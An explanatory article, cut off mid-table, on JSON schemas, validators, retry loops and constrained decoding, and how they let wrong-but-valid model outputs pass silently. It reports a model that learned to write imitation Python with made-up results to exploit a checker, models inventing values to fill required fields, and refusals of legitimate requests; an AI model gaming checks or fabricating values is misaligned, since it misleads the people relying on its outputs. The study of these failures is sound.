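# Structured Response Formats and Silent Failures in Automatically Checked Language-Model Outputs

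## Why automatic checking needs a fixed response format

Automatic checking of language-model outputs means that software, not a person, decides whether a response is acceptable. The software might compare the response with a known answer, run tests on it, or give it to a second model to grade. The main reason to automate checking is scale. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on up to 5,324 records each. That is roughly 110,000 responses, most of them with several values to check, which is too many to grade by hand. But a program can only grade an answer it can find, and whether it finds the answer depends on how the model wrote the response.

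### From prompt to score

Take an invented case. A company wants the payment details from its suppliers' invoices, and one invoice reads "Total due: €64.50, payable within 30 days." A program puts the invoice text into a prompt, adds instructions on how to answer, and sends it to the model. The model generates a response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time:

```json
{"total": 64.50, "currency": "EUR", "days_to_pay": 30}
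```

This is JSON, a plain-text notation that pairs names with values inside braces. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, a guide for developers, describes it as one of the most widely used formats for exchanging data between applications. The prompt also carried a *schema*, a machine-readable description of the fields, types and permitted values that a response must have:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
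  "properties": {
    "total": {"type": "number"},
    "currency": {"enum": ["EUR", "USD", "GBP"]},
    "days_to_pay": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 0}
  },
  "required": ["total", "currency", "days_to_pay"]
}
```

Checking starts with a *parser*, which turns the string of characters into data that a program can look up by name. If the model left off the closing brace, the parser stops with an error. Next, a validator tests the parsed object against the schema. If the model put quotation marks around 64.50, the response still parses, but the total is now text instead of a number, so validation fails. A currency of "euros" fails too. OpenAI's JSON mode ensures only that a response is valid JSON, while its Structured Outputs feature also ensures that the response follows the schema. An output that passes both tests has *schema validity*, even if its contents are false.

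Next, the *extractor*, a rule or program, picks the final answer out of the model's text. With JSON, it does little more than read the field `total`. Prose is harder because a reasonable-sounding rule such as "take the last number" can pick the wrong one. From "The total is 64.50 euros, due in 30 days," that rule returns 30 instead of 64.50.

The last stage evaluates the response. Where one right answer exists, the program compares the extracted value with an *answer key*, a prepared list of correct answers. Where many different responses could be good, as with a summary or a letter, the program may use an *LLM judge*, a language model that scores outputs, usually by a *rubric* of written criteria. For program code, a set of tests replaces the answer key. Singh and colleagues parse the response, validate it against a schema, and then compare it with the answer key field by field. In their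 scoring, a response that fails to parse or breaks the schema gets zero for content, however good its values are.

### One answer in five spellings

A model is asked to divide 7 by 5, and a checker compares its response character by character with the answer key, `1.4`. All five responses below are correct.

| Response | Verdict | What the checker would need in order to accept it |
|---|---|---|
| `1.4` | accept | nothing |
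| `1.40` | reject | a rule that reads both sides as numbers |
| `7/5` | reject | a rule that works out fractions |
| `1.4.` | reject | a rule that strips the full stop |
| `The answer is 1.4` | reject | an extractor that finds the number in a sentence |

Cases like this occur in practice. *PoTRE* (2026), a paper on reasoning methods, lists correct answers that exact matching rejected, including 7/5 where the key was 1.4 and answers with boilerplate such as "The answer is A". Names cause the same problem. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) gives the example of a model that answers "the FBI" or "F.B.I." when the key is "Federal Bureau of Investigation".

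Different people write these repair rules differently. In *Auditing the Judge* (2026), the rule for one set of mathematics problems treats 64, 64.0 and 64.00 as the same answer, while the rule for another set accepts several typeset versions of one half but not 0.5. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote correct answers without changing their meaning and ran them through four widely used checker configurations. The most lenient accepted 95.2% of the rewrites and the strictest 53.8%. Two of the four rejected a correctly typeset ½ when a full stop followed it.

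Suppose the schema requires an object with one field, `answer`, whose value must be a number. Then 1.4 and 1.40 parse to the same value, so the comparison no longer depends on how the number is written. An answer given as a fraction, with a stray full stop, or as a sentence breaks the format, so the program can reject it and ask again instead of marking a right answer wrong. A fixed format makes checking more reliable but doesn't make the model better at division.

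### Valid and false

Go back to the invoice and suppose that the model had swapped two digits:

```json
{"total": 46.50, "currency": "EUR", "days_to_pay": 30}
```

The object parses, the total is a number, the currency is on the allowed list, and every required field is present. But the total is wrong, so the company will underpay its supplier by 18 euros.

A better validator would not help, because a validator only checks the object against the schema and never receives the invoice. JSON Schema (2020) defines validation in terms of constraints on the structure of data. IETF's *JSON Schema* (2026), a draft from the body that standardises internet protocols, describes a schema as rules that divide JSON documents into those inside a set and those outside it. The object with 46.50 is inside the set, as it would be with any other number.

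Real outputs go wrong in the same way. Singh and colleagues report that a meeting transcript gave a product's target market as people aged 15 to 35, but a model filled the field with "25 to 35". Another model changed "country music artist" to "American country music artist", which the source text did not support. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, describes a model turning a request for a 30-minute meeting into a well-formed calendar entry with the right date, time, attendee and topic, but a duration of 180 minutes. A schema that capped meetings at two hours would have caught this error, but not an incorrect duration of 60 minutes.

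Only a check that uses information from outside the schema, such as an answer key, can find these errors. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) shows three such cases, in which a model's tool call satisfied the schema completely but a benchmark's scorer rejected it because an argument differed from the reference answer. Outside a benchmark, a reference answer is usually not available.

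### Two kinds of failure, two kinds of checker error

A *detectable failure*, such as the missing brace, is an output that the caller can see is unusable because it does not parse, breaks the schema, or is a refusal. A *silent failure*, such as the swapped digits, is a wrong output that the check accepts.

Both terms describe outputs. A second pair describes the checker. A *false pass* is the acceptance of a wrong output, and a *false fail* is the rejection of a right one. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, use the statistical names, false positive and false negative, and define the rates as conditional probabilities:

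$$\rho^+ = P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong}), \qquad \rho^- = P(\text{reject} \mid \text{right})$$

Four of the five spellings of 1.4 produced false fails. False passes also happen, even when there is an answer key. One checker that Xin tested tolerates a numerical difference of one part in ten thousand, presumably to allow for rounding, so it accepts 10,001 when the key is 10,000. It rejected every off-by-one answer when the key was below 10,000 and accepted every one when the key was 10,000 or higher.

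A detectable failure can also be a false fail. Models often wrap JSON in a markdown fence, the backticks that mark a block of code, and a strict parser rejects the whole response. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Amit Verma (2026) stripped the fence from 681 responses rejected this way and found that 48.0% of them then satisfied the schema. Any of those with the right content had failed only because of the fence.

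### Splitting a thousand outputs four ways

A single accuracy figure runs the two kinds of failure together. Ahmed, Dunaev and colleagues (2026), in *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong*, a study of software that takes pizza orders, keep them apart by assigning every output to exactly one of four outcomes:

$$A + S + D_{\text{parse}} + D_{\text{refuse}} = 1$$

Here $A$ is the share of outputs that are correct, $S$ (the *silent error rate*) is the share that are accepted but wrong, $D_{\text{parse}}$ is the share that do not parse, and $D_{\text{refuse}}$ is the share in which the model declined a legitimate request. If the output must follow a schema, outputs that parse but violate it can count toward $D_{\text{parse}}$, because the caller can detect them too.

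An invented example shows why the split is worthwhile. A system produces 1,000 outputs, 40 of which don't parse. Its owner then turns on *constrained decoding*, which blocks any token that would break the schema as the text is generated. All 40 now parse, but only 15 of them are correct and the other 25 are wrong.

| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 850 | 865 |
| Silent failure | 60 | 85 |
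| Unparseable | 40 | 0 |
| Refused | 50 | 50 |

Accuracy rises from 85.0% to 86.5% and parse errors disappear, which most dashboards would show as an improvement. But the silent error rate also rises, from 6.0% to 8.5%. Of the outputs that the system accepts and acts on, 85 in 950 (8.9%) are now wrong, up from 60 in 910 (6.6%).

Whether the change is worthwhile for the owner depends on how much loss each kind of failure causes. Let $c$ be the loss from a silent failure and $d$ the loss from a detectable one. The change removes 40 detectable failures and adds 25 silent ones, so it is worthwhile only if $25c < 40d$, or when a silent failure is less than 1.6 times as bad as a detectable one. If a fraction $p$ of the rescued outputs are correct, this break-even ratio is $1/(1-p)$. At $p = 0.9$ the ratio is 10, so enforcement is easy to justify.

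The reason the outputs failed to parse therefore matters a great deal. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) tested five small models and found a case where $p$ is close to 1. Two models had read a receipt correctly but wrote the prices as text, and forcing them to write numbers raised their accuracy on that task from zero to 100%. Another task required the model to request two actions, a web search and an email. The smallest model requested only the search, with or without the constraint, because the schema accepted a single action. A slightly larger model requested both and received full marks, even though the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

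In Ray's main experiment, which covered several models of under 3 billion parameters, enforcing a schema raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%. However, the share that were valid and correct fell from 12.0% to 11.0%, while the share that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. The net gain in valid outputs therefore consisted entirely of silent failures. These models failed most of the tasks even without enforcement, and the figures should not be applied to a large current model. They do show that an owner has to test the invented example's assumption that enforcement rescues 15 correct outputs. The example also assumes that enforcement leaves the other 960 outputs unchanged, but Ray's calendar test, in which every object was valid under both methods, found that enforcement can worsen outputs that would have parsed without it.

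### Where an accepted error does its damage

Benchmarks are the most familiar use of these checks. The two checker errors do comparable harm there, since a false pass makes a model's score too high and a false fail makes it too low.

When a program acts on a model's output, a silent failure can do more harm than a detectable one. Companies use models to turn invoices, medical records and other documents into database entries. In the usual loop, which Amit Verma describes, the program validates each response and, if validation fails, sends the request again with the error message attached, up to three more times in that study. A silent failure passes validation, so it enters the database and later programs use it as if it were correct. Such failures may be common. Singh and colleagues found that 97.2% of the responses from the best model on text records passed the schema, but the model matched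 only 83.0% of the expected values exactly, a measure they call value accuracy.

Mistakes matter even more in tool calls, in which a model asks other software to do something. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of a standard for connecting models to outside systems, each tool comes with a description of its schema. The tool can carry out a call that fits the schema. As Ray points out, a calendar would accept the 180-minute entry and book the wrong meeting.

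Training can amplify a checker's errors. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now a standard way to improve a model's reasoning, the model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever the checker accepts. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added errors to an otherwise perfect arithmetic checker to see what the model would learn from them. When the checker wrongly rejected right answers in one particular notation, the model stopped using that notation and eventually did about as well as with a clean checker, though it took longer. The model fared much worse when the checker wrongly accepted any response containing the word "python". It learned to write imitation Python code with made-up results, and its real accuracy fell to almost nothing (0.6%, by Gupta and Joshi's account, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker).

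Not every false pass does this. Gupta and Joshi found that random errors mostly slow training down, and they cite a study in which leaky tests for short programs inflated the training reward without affecting accuracy on new problems. A false pass is dangerous when the model can learn to produce it on demand.

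## Writing a schema that exposes errors

A validator can reject only what the schema forbids, so any other wrong output passes silently. No program enforces a rule that appears only in a field's description. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference on live commercial data services. The study sent 219 slightly altered requests, such as `vice_president` where a service expected `vp`, and excluded those that the service interpreted correctly. When the schema contained the rule, all 111 bad requests produced an error. When the rule existed only in prose, 44 of 61 failed silently, for example by returning an empty result that looked like "no matches". Li, Guo and colleagues are affiliated with Monid, the company whose validator raised 110 of the 111 errors, but any validator that enforces its schema should behave the same way.

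### Closed lists, types and units

A closed list of permitted values, called an *enum* in JSON Schema, exposes misspelt and invented values. Li and colleagues tested a service whose description of its department field gave only one example of at least eighteen accepted terms. Twelve models filled that field wrongly in all 88 attempts, but in none of 89 when the schema included the full list.

However, a closed list can hide a case that doesn't fit it. Another service described the options for a car's condition as "used or new", although it also accepted a code for certified pre-owned cars. When the task called for certified pre-owned cars, the models sent `used` in all 23 attempts and received plausible rows for the wrong cars. Free text would let a model write what the task called for, but the checker would have to handle many spellings.

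Software that corrects values before validation can also hide errors. The circuit-design pipeline in *Validation and Simulation Catch Different Errors* (2026) changes `rezistor` to `resistor` but does not replace a relay with a switch, because the resulting circuit would run even though it wasn't the one requested.

A numeric type catches a number written as a word, such as "sixty-four", but does not specify the unit. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026), a study of how to check tool calls, excluded two pairs of values, 5.0 versus 0.05 and 16 versus 1600, because the schema did not specify the unit. Naming the field `discount_percent` and limiting it to a range of 0 to 100 would make the unit clear and reject 1600, but the schema would still accept 0.05 from a model that wrote 5% as a fraction.

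### Required fields and limits

If an optional field is absent, the caller cannot tell whether the document lacked the value or the model missed it. *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for extracting data from documents, therefore distinguishes a present value, an explicit null (JSON's marker for "no value") and a missing field. A schema can make the same distinction by requiring the field but allowing null. Validation can then detect an omitted field, but a null returned for a value the document states is still a silent failure.

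Requiring a field does not ensure that it contains anything useful. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) made 164 faulty variants of synthetic decision records, each with one planted defect. Schema validation rejected every variant with a deleted required field and none of the others. It also accepted a record whose main text fields were empty. A minimum length would have caught the empty text but not filler. *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extraction from images, prompts models to fill any required field they cannot extract with the first listed value or a row of `#` characters. A program can detect the `#` characters, but it cannot distinguish a default taken from the list from a real answer.

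Patterns and length limits expose malformed codes and runaway text, but they also reject reasonable answers. Amit Verma required identifiers of 3 to 31 lower-case letters, digits and underscores, starting with a letter. For an entity named after a street address, a model returned `888_7th_avenue`, which is faithful to the name but starts with a digit. Both `building_888_7th_avenue` and `avenue_888_7th` would pass. The task has no rule for choosing between them, so two runs could give the same building different valid identifiers, and a later program would fail to match them.

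In the same study, 18 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 28 failures were texts over a length limit, such as answers of 417 to 500 characters where the schema allowed 400. When Verma rechecked the 178 stored outputs against a schema with higher limits, all 18 passed, and the failure rate fell from 15.7% to 5.6%. Those 18 rejections were unnecessary if no later program needed the original limits.

### A value for "cannot determine"

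If an invoice gives no currency and the schema allows only `EUR`, `USD` and `GBP`, the model must either break the schema or guess a currency, and a validator will accept any of the three. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested this situation with social-media posts that showed the number of replies but not their text, so any public reaction a model reported was invented. Thirteen models described the reaction in prose, in a form that allowed "insufficient evidence", and in a form with required fields and no such value.

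| Model | Invented a reaction in prose | Form with "insufficient evidence" | Form without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Nine open-weight models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

Usman concludes that the form causes models to invent reactions. The GPT-5.5 row supports this well, but most of the other models invented reactions in prose too, so the schema cannot be the main cause for them. Haiku's rate is 0% because it broke the format in all 40 trials and explained in prose why it could not fill the fields. Opus did the same in 39 of 53 trials. A pipeline would log these responses as errors, which is much better than storing an invented reaction.

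A second test used support tickets for calls that nobody had transcribed. In 20 of 20 trials, GPT-5.5 invented a value for the customer's sentiment, a field restricted to a closed list that had no option for a disclaimer. It never invented a customer quote for the free-text field in the same object, and instead wrote disclaimers such as "no quote available".

Adding the value does not ensure that a model will use it. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the correct option from multiple-choice maths questions and let models answer ABSTAIN. Nine models still chose a wrong option between 9.9% and 52.2% of the time. On questions that Gemini-3.0-Flash had consistently answered correctly before the removal, it chose a wrong option 31.2% of the time when the prompt gave only the penalty for a wrong answer. Also telling it to abstain if no option was valid reduced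 that to 9.1%. Changing the size of the penalty had little effect. A schema's description of "cannot determine" should therefore state when to use it.

The opposite risk is that a model returns `not_stated` when the input does contain the answer. This did not happen in Usman's control test, where GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled every field correctly once the ticket included a transcript, but those were easy cases. It also helps to separate `not_stated` from `other`, since an invoice in Swiss francs states its currency even if the schema doesn't list francs.

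### A field for quoted evidence

A schema can also require a quote from the source to support each value. In *BatteryLake* (2026), a system for collecting battery data, every value comes with a verbatim quote or an explicit "not stated". A program can check that the quote occurs in the source and that the number occurs in the quote. These checks would catch the invoice total of 46.50 from the previous section, because the quote would read "Total due: €64.50".

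*Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites* (2026) applied such checks to satellite test records. The checks turned the remaining plausible errors into missing values, which a later program can detect, but they also lost some correct values. Asking for quotes caused some new errors. One wrong value passed the general check because the quoted sentence stated "65 g", and only a rule written for that field removed it. In *VERDICT* (2026), a study of extraction from chemistry articles, 15 of 235 numbers appeared in the source article but were put in the wrong field, so a check that only looks for the number in the source would accept all 15.

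Quote checks also reject correct outputs. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) found that 90.12% of 5.4 million quotes about plants and animals appeared verbatim in the stored text. More than a third of the misses came from a single field whose evidence was stored elsewhere, and others failed because the database had altered their quotation marks. In *Hybrid AI Patterns*, Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026) found that an 8-billion-parameter model scored 45% on extraction with a strict quote rule and 60% with no rule, because the strict rule threw out correct values. They conclude that the rule must suit the model's ability to quote.

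### Rules that need code

JSON Schema can compare a field with fixed values, and its `if` and `then` keywords can make the rule for one field depend on the value of another. It cannot compare the values of two fields, look up a product in a catalogue, or search the source document. The tianpan.co blog post *Structured Output Is Not Validated Output* gives examples of errors that a schema accepts: a total that differs from the sum of its line items, and a well-formed product code that matches no product. It also mentions the date 2026-02-30, which satisfies any pattern that only counts digits.

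Verma wrote such rules with Pydantic, a Python library for checking data. One required the main entity to be on the list of entities, and another required `entity_count` to equal the length of that list. The count adds no information, so its only use is to expose a mistake when it disagrees with the list. If the model leaves an entity off the list and counts only the rest, the two fields agree and the check misses the omission.

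A sensible order is to fix mechanical faults, then parse, validate against the schema, run the rules in code, and finally check values against the source. *Validation and Simulation Catch Different Errors* argues that an error a simple program can correct should not require another call to the model. An output that fails at one stage never reaches the next, so Verma's finding of no disagreements between fields applies only to outputs that had passed the earlier stages.

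### What 1,126 failures had in common

The same concealment distorted the validity rate in Verma's study. Nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered questions from two public datasets in three steps, listing the entities, gathering facts about them, and writing an answer. The prompt stated a schema for each step, but nothing enforced it during generation. Of 3,997 attempts, 1,126 (28.2%) failed validation. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 878 of those failures, and without it the failure rate was 9.3%.

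Verma's classifier gave each failure one label. It first checked the raw text for a markdown fence, prose before the JSON, or a copy of the schema in place of an answer. If it found none of these, it used the error type that Pydantic had reported. Fences accounted for 681 failures, length limits for 263, patterns for 126, copied schemas for 38, and everything else for 18. In a blind check, Verma's hand labels agreed with the classifier on only 69 of 100 failures. Many of the disagreements arose because a human reader could not see that a text was slightly too long, so the result reflects the difficulty of labelling by eye more than the quality of the classifier.

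GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o failed at similar rates (13.6%, 15.7% and 16.0%) but for different reasons. The main cause was patterns for GPT-4o-mini, length limits for Sonnet, and copied schemas for GPT-4o, and each needs a different fix.

When Verma removed the fences, 48.0% of the fenced outputs passed, but 354 broke another rule, nearly always a length limit. All 475 of Haiku's first attempts had a fence and failed, and retries fixed 451 of them. The other 24 had a text over the length limit on every attempt, but as long as the fence was there, the error message reported only invalid JSON. Across all models, 32.2% of retry messages reported a parse error but left out an underlying schema violation.

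It also changes how to read a new prompt. Verma gave Haiku a prompt with examples of correct and incorrect formatting:

| Share of attempts | Original prompt | Prompt with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Failed validation | 64.9% | 50.0% |
| Had a fence | 49.0% | 25.0% |
| Failed visibly on length | 14.4% | 22.7% |
| Too long, including under a fence | 37.8% | 36.9% |

The last row shows that texts were too long about as often with the new prompt as before. The visible failures make the model look wordier only because there were fewer fences to hide the overlong texts. The two sets of attempts differed in size and questions, so they don't establish which prompt is better, even though the validity rate suggests a clear improvement.

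### Validate and retry

In the retry loop from the previous section, the program sends a rejected response back to the model with the validator's errors, then checks the new response the same way. The loop ends when a response passes. If none passes after a fixed number of retries, the program records a failure, ideally for a person to review.

In *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability*, Shen (2026) ran this loop with three small models on 320 constructed clinical cases. Validity rose from 89.0% to 99.0%, and the third retry fixed nothing further. Typical repairs changed `BD` to `BID` (both mean "twice daily") or `CPT_74140` to `74140`. Retries suit such errors because the right value has an obvious valid form.

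A schema may have no valid way to express a correct value. One drug dose used the unit mg/kg/hour, which was not on the schema's list, and the loop ended in failure. If the model had switched to `mg`, the response could have passed with a different dose. The same schema has flags for whether someone has checked for allergies and drug interactions, but permits only `true`. If the model truthfully answers `false`, the loop sends the response back as an error, so the loop can end only in `true` or in failure.

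There is little direct evidence on how often retries make models invent values. Shen did not assess clinical correctness, and Verma did not check whether the content was true. Usman did not run retries, but Haiku's 40 refusals are a likely place to look for the effect, because a retry loop would have sent each one back with a request for the missing fields. To measure the effect, a developer could log every attempt, find the fields that changed during a retry, and compare their old and new values with an answer key.

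The content of the error message also affects whether a retry succeeds. Handschuh and colleagues had a model repair faulty rules for a rule engine. It succeeded at the first request in 5 of 10 runs when the message said only that a semicolon was expected, and in 10 of 10 when the message named the fix. Their loop stops early if the same error comes back twice. *Failing to Explore* (2026), a study of models on interactive tasks, found that retrying worked better without showing the error, because models that saw it often repeated the invalid query. Part of the benefit of a retry may therefore come from simply trying again. Verma's study cannot separate this benefit from the effect of the error message, since every retry included the error.

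An error message can help only if the validator detects the error. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) changed tool interfaces and recorded which wrong calls a validator could detect. Among wrong calls on tasks the model had handled correctly before the change, the validator missed 2 of 22 on one benchmark and none of 45 on another. Among all wrong calls, including those on tasks the model had already failed, it missed 22 of 85 and 11 of 84, respectively.

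### One schema, before and after

The invoice schema from the previous section had three required fields:

```json
"total": {"type": "number"},
"currency": {"enum": ["EUR", "USD", "GBP"]},
"days_to_pay": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 0}
```

A revised version requires all six of these:

```json
"total": {"type": ["number", "null"],
  "description": "Amount due, tax included, as 64.50 and not 6450. null if not stated."},
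"total_quote": {"type": ["string", "null"]},
"currency": {"enum": ["EUR", "USD", "GBP", "other", "not_stated"],
  "description": "not_stated if the invoice has no currency symbol, code or name."},
"currency_quote": {"type": ["string", "null"]},
"days_to_pay": {"type": ["integer", "null"], "minimum": 0,
  "description": "Days allowed for payment. null if not stated."},
"days_quote": {"type": ["string", "null"]}
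```

Code also checks that every quote occurs in the invoice and that every stated value occurs in its quote, with € counting as `EUR`. For example, an invoice might read "Subtotal 53.75, VAT 10.75, total due 64.50, payable within 30 days" and give no currency.

| Value in the response | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| `total` is 46.50, with the quote "total due 64.50" | accept | reject |
| `currency` is `EUR` | accept | reject |
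| `currency` is `not_stated` | reject | accept |
| `total` is 53.75, with the quote "Subtotal 53.75" | accept | accept |

The revised check can also reject correct values. For example, it will reject a correct total written as "64,50" unless the code reads the comma as a decimal point. The subtotal in the last row remains a silent failure, since both the number and the quote come from the invoice. Catching it would require separate schema fields for the subtotal and the tax, and a rule in the code that they add up to the total.

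## Getting the model to follow the format, and what that does to its answers

The revised invoice schema is useful only if the model writes an object that fits it. The simplest method is to put the schema or an example in the prompt, but the model can ignore it. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, asked six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, for JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. On average, 55.7% of the responses were valid.

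Constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the format, raised the share of valid responses to 92.2%. It does not guarantee validity, because a response can reach its length limit before the closing brace.

The third method is to let the model reason in ordinary text and format the answer afterwards. A second call can do the formatting, or the software can switch on the format constraint partway through a single response. Many recent models also have a thinking mode, in which they write out their reasoning before the visible response begins.

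*Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (Willard and Louf, 2023) is a standard reference for constrained decoding. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam et al., 2024) reported that format restrictions lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks, and that stricter restrictions lowered it more. This loss is the *format cost*. Many researchers blamed the blocking of tokens, and *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park et al., 2024) proposed a correction.

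### Masking, token by token

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Constrained decoding sets the probability of each forbidden token to zero (this is called masking) and divides the others by their total, so that they again add up to 1:

$$P_C(s_t) = \begin{cases} P(s_t)/Z_t & \text{if the grammar allows } s_t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

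Here $Z_t$ is the total probability of the allowed tokens at step $t$. Suppose the model has read the invoice for €64.50 and is about to write the total under the original schema, which requires a number. The probabilities below are invented.

| Text so far | Next token | Model's probability | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `{"total": ` | `"` | 0.60 | blocked |
| | `64` | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| | `46` | 0.04 | 0.10 |
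| `{"total": 64` | `.` | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| | `,` | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| | ` euros` | 0.10 | blocked |
| `{"total": 64,` | `50` | 0.95 | blocked |
| | ` "` | 0.05 | 1.00 |

At the first step, the mask correctly blocks the model's most likely token, a quotation mark that would start a text value, and the model produces a number instead. At the second step, the model writes a comma after 64, since many Europeans write the amount as 64,50. The mask allows the comma because it ends a field in JSON, but then blocks `50` because the name of the next field must follow. The total is wrongly left at 64.

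If the model always completes `64.` and `46` with the right cents, the final outputs are as follows:

| Output | Model alone | With masking | Model's own preferences among valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64.50 (correct) | 18.0% | 50.0% | 79.2% |
| 64 (silent failure) | 0.7% | 40.0% | 3.2% |
| 46.50 (silent failure) | 4.0% | 10.0% | 17.6% |
| Invalid (detectable failure) | 77.3% | 0% | 0% |

Masking nearly triples the share of correct totals, but it raises silent failures from 4.7% to 50%. The mask checks only the next token, so it lets the model begin an answer whose natural continuation it will later block.

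Park and colleagues aim for the distribution in the last column, which discards the invalid outputs and keeps the relative probabilities of the valid ones. Computing it exactly is intractable for real grammars, so practical methods approximate it. Sampling repeatedly from the same prompt until an output validates gives the exact distribution, but would take 4.4 attempts on average in this example.

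### Is it the request or the mask?

Measuring how much of the drop in answer quality comes from masking requires three conditions: free text, the format requested in the prompt, and the same request with enforcement. Two studies ran all three. Lee and colleagues attribute most of the drop to the request, but Luv Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, attributes it to the decoder. The first column of figures below is the average for Lee and colleagues' six open-weight models, and the others are Luv Verma's.

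| Accuracy (%) | Six open-weight models | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 61.5 | 90.9 | 73.8 | 83.9 |
| Format requested | 57.3 | 95.1 | 79.5 | 80.5 |
| Format enforced | 55.7 | 93.9 | 75.1 | 55.2 |
| Cost of request | 4.2 | −4.2 | −5.7 | 3.4 |
| Added cost of enforcement | 1.6 | 1.2 | 4.4 | 25.3 |

A negative value means a gain. Luv Verma describes the enforced result for gpt-oss-20b as noisy, so the evidence against the decoder comes mainly from Llama.

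The tasks differed a great deal. Luv Verma used 200 grade-school word problems and asked only for JSON. Lee and colleagues used competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles, in four formats. Both sets of figures are for models with thinking mode off. (Luv Verma's first run had left it on, which cut off many responses before the answer and produced a false 27-point cost.)

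Qwen3-8B, which was in both studies, gained 4.2 points on the word problems when asked for JSON but lost 9.1 points on competition mathematics. Enforcing the format increased that loss to 15.6 points. The effect of asking for JSON can therefore vary for the same model. Lee and colleagues found that enforcement had a small effect on average, but the Qwen3-8B result shows that some individual effects were larger.

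A mathematical result helps to reconcile the two studies. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that masking cannot make a correct final answer less likely, provided that the constraint permits that answer and that the prompt and the preceding reasoning stay the same. Masking divides the answer's probability by the $Z$ at each step, and no $Z$ is greater than 1:

$$P_C(Y) = \frac{P(Y)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_T} \geq P(Y)$$

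In the invoice example, this gives 0.18 / (0.40 × 0.90) = 0.50 for the correct total. The same algebra applies to a whole response, including its reasoning, if the mask blocks only what the validator would reject. Every valid response becomes at least as likely as before, so the share of responses that are both valid and correct cannot fall. The theorem does not rule out an increase in silent failures.

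Measured accuracy can still fall if the scorer also gives credit for right answers in invalid responses. If Luv Verma used the same prompt for both conditions, the 25.3 points that Llama lost must have come from such responses, so at least a quarter of Llama's responses to the plain request must have broken the grammar and still contained the right answer. The most likely reason is that Llama wrote its working in prose around the JSON object, which enforcement would have prevented.

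On this account, the two studies may be observing the same loss at different points. The loss appears at the prompt when a model follows the format request and leaves out its written reasoning, and at the decoder when a model ignores the request and keeps that reasoning until the mask removes it. Lee and colleagues' data on length fit this explanation. In 71% of about 110,000 pairs, the formatted response was shorter than the free one, with a median difference of 162 tokens. Correct answers became wrong most often, over 40% of the time, where the format had changed the length most.

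How a study scores invalid responses can change whether enforcing a format appears to help or hurt accuracy. Lee and colleagues search an invalid response for its answer, whereas Nguyen and colleagues mark it wrong, even if the only fault is a markdown fence. When Nguyen and colleagues asked Gemma 2 9B for JSON on word problems without enforcing the format, 0.2% of its responses parsed and it scored zero. With enforcement, it scored 86.7%. Stripping the fences might have recovered much of that gain without changing the decoder.

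Nguyen and colleagues also separated the effect of the format from that of rules about the answer. The task was to join the last letters of four names. When the models reasoned freely and then wrote a JSON answer, enforcing the format alone changed accuracy by about a point or less for nine of ten models. Also requiring exactly four letters in the answer raised accuracy by as much as 17.4 points. In one case, the model had correctly listed o, y, a and a but answered "oya", and the rule made it write "oyaa". The model with the largest gain, a Llama model, reached 71.0% accuracy. Its other answers were wrong but had four letters, so a validator with the same rule would accept them.

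A mask that conflicts with the prompt lowers accuracy. In a small test on film reviews, Nguyen and colleagues asked for "Positive" or "Negative" but allowed only synonyms such as "Good" or "Bad". The four models' accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points.

### Room to reason

Lee and colleagues found that requiring a format did little harm to accuracy in three recent closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano. Asking for a format raised their average accuracy by between 1.2 and 2.5 points. Enforcing the format did no harm with JSON but sometimes did with other formats. GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy in mathematics fell by 59.4 points when the researchers enforced an XML grammar. The model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints", which satisfied the grammar. The older GPT-5-nano scored 86.7% on an identical XML prompt with enforcement,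 so the drop is specific to the newer model.

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, found a large cost in one of the same models. On 100 hard mathematics problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5% when the prompt asked for JSON. The schema explains most of the disagreement. Lee and colleagues asked for two fields, one for reasoning and one for the answer. Fan's main prompt took 1,774 characters to describe a nested object with fields for the known values, the approach, each step and its verification. Fan then compared schemas of different sizes:

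| Accuracy (%) | Free reasoning | Answer field only | One reasoning field added | Full nested schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3 | 91.7 | 95.7 | 93.0 |
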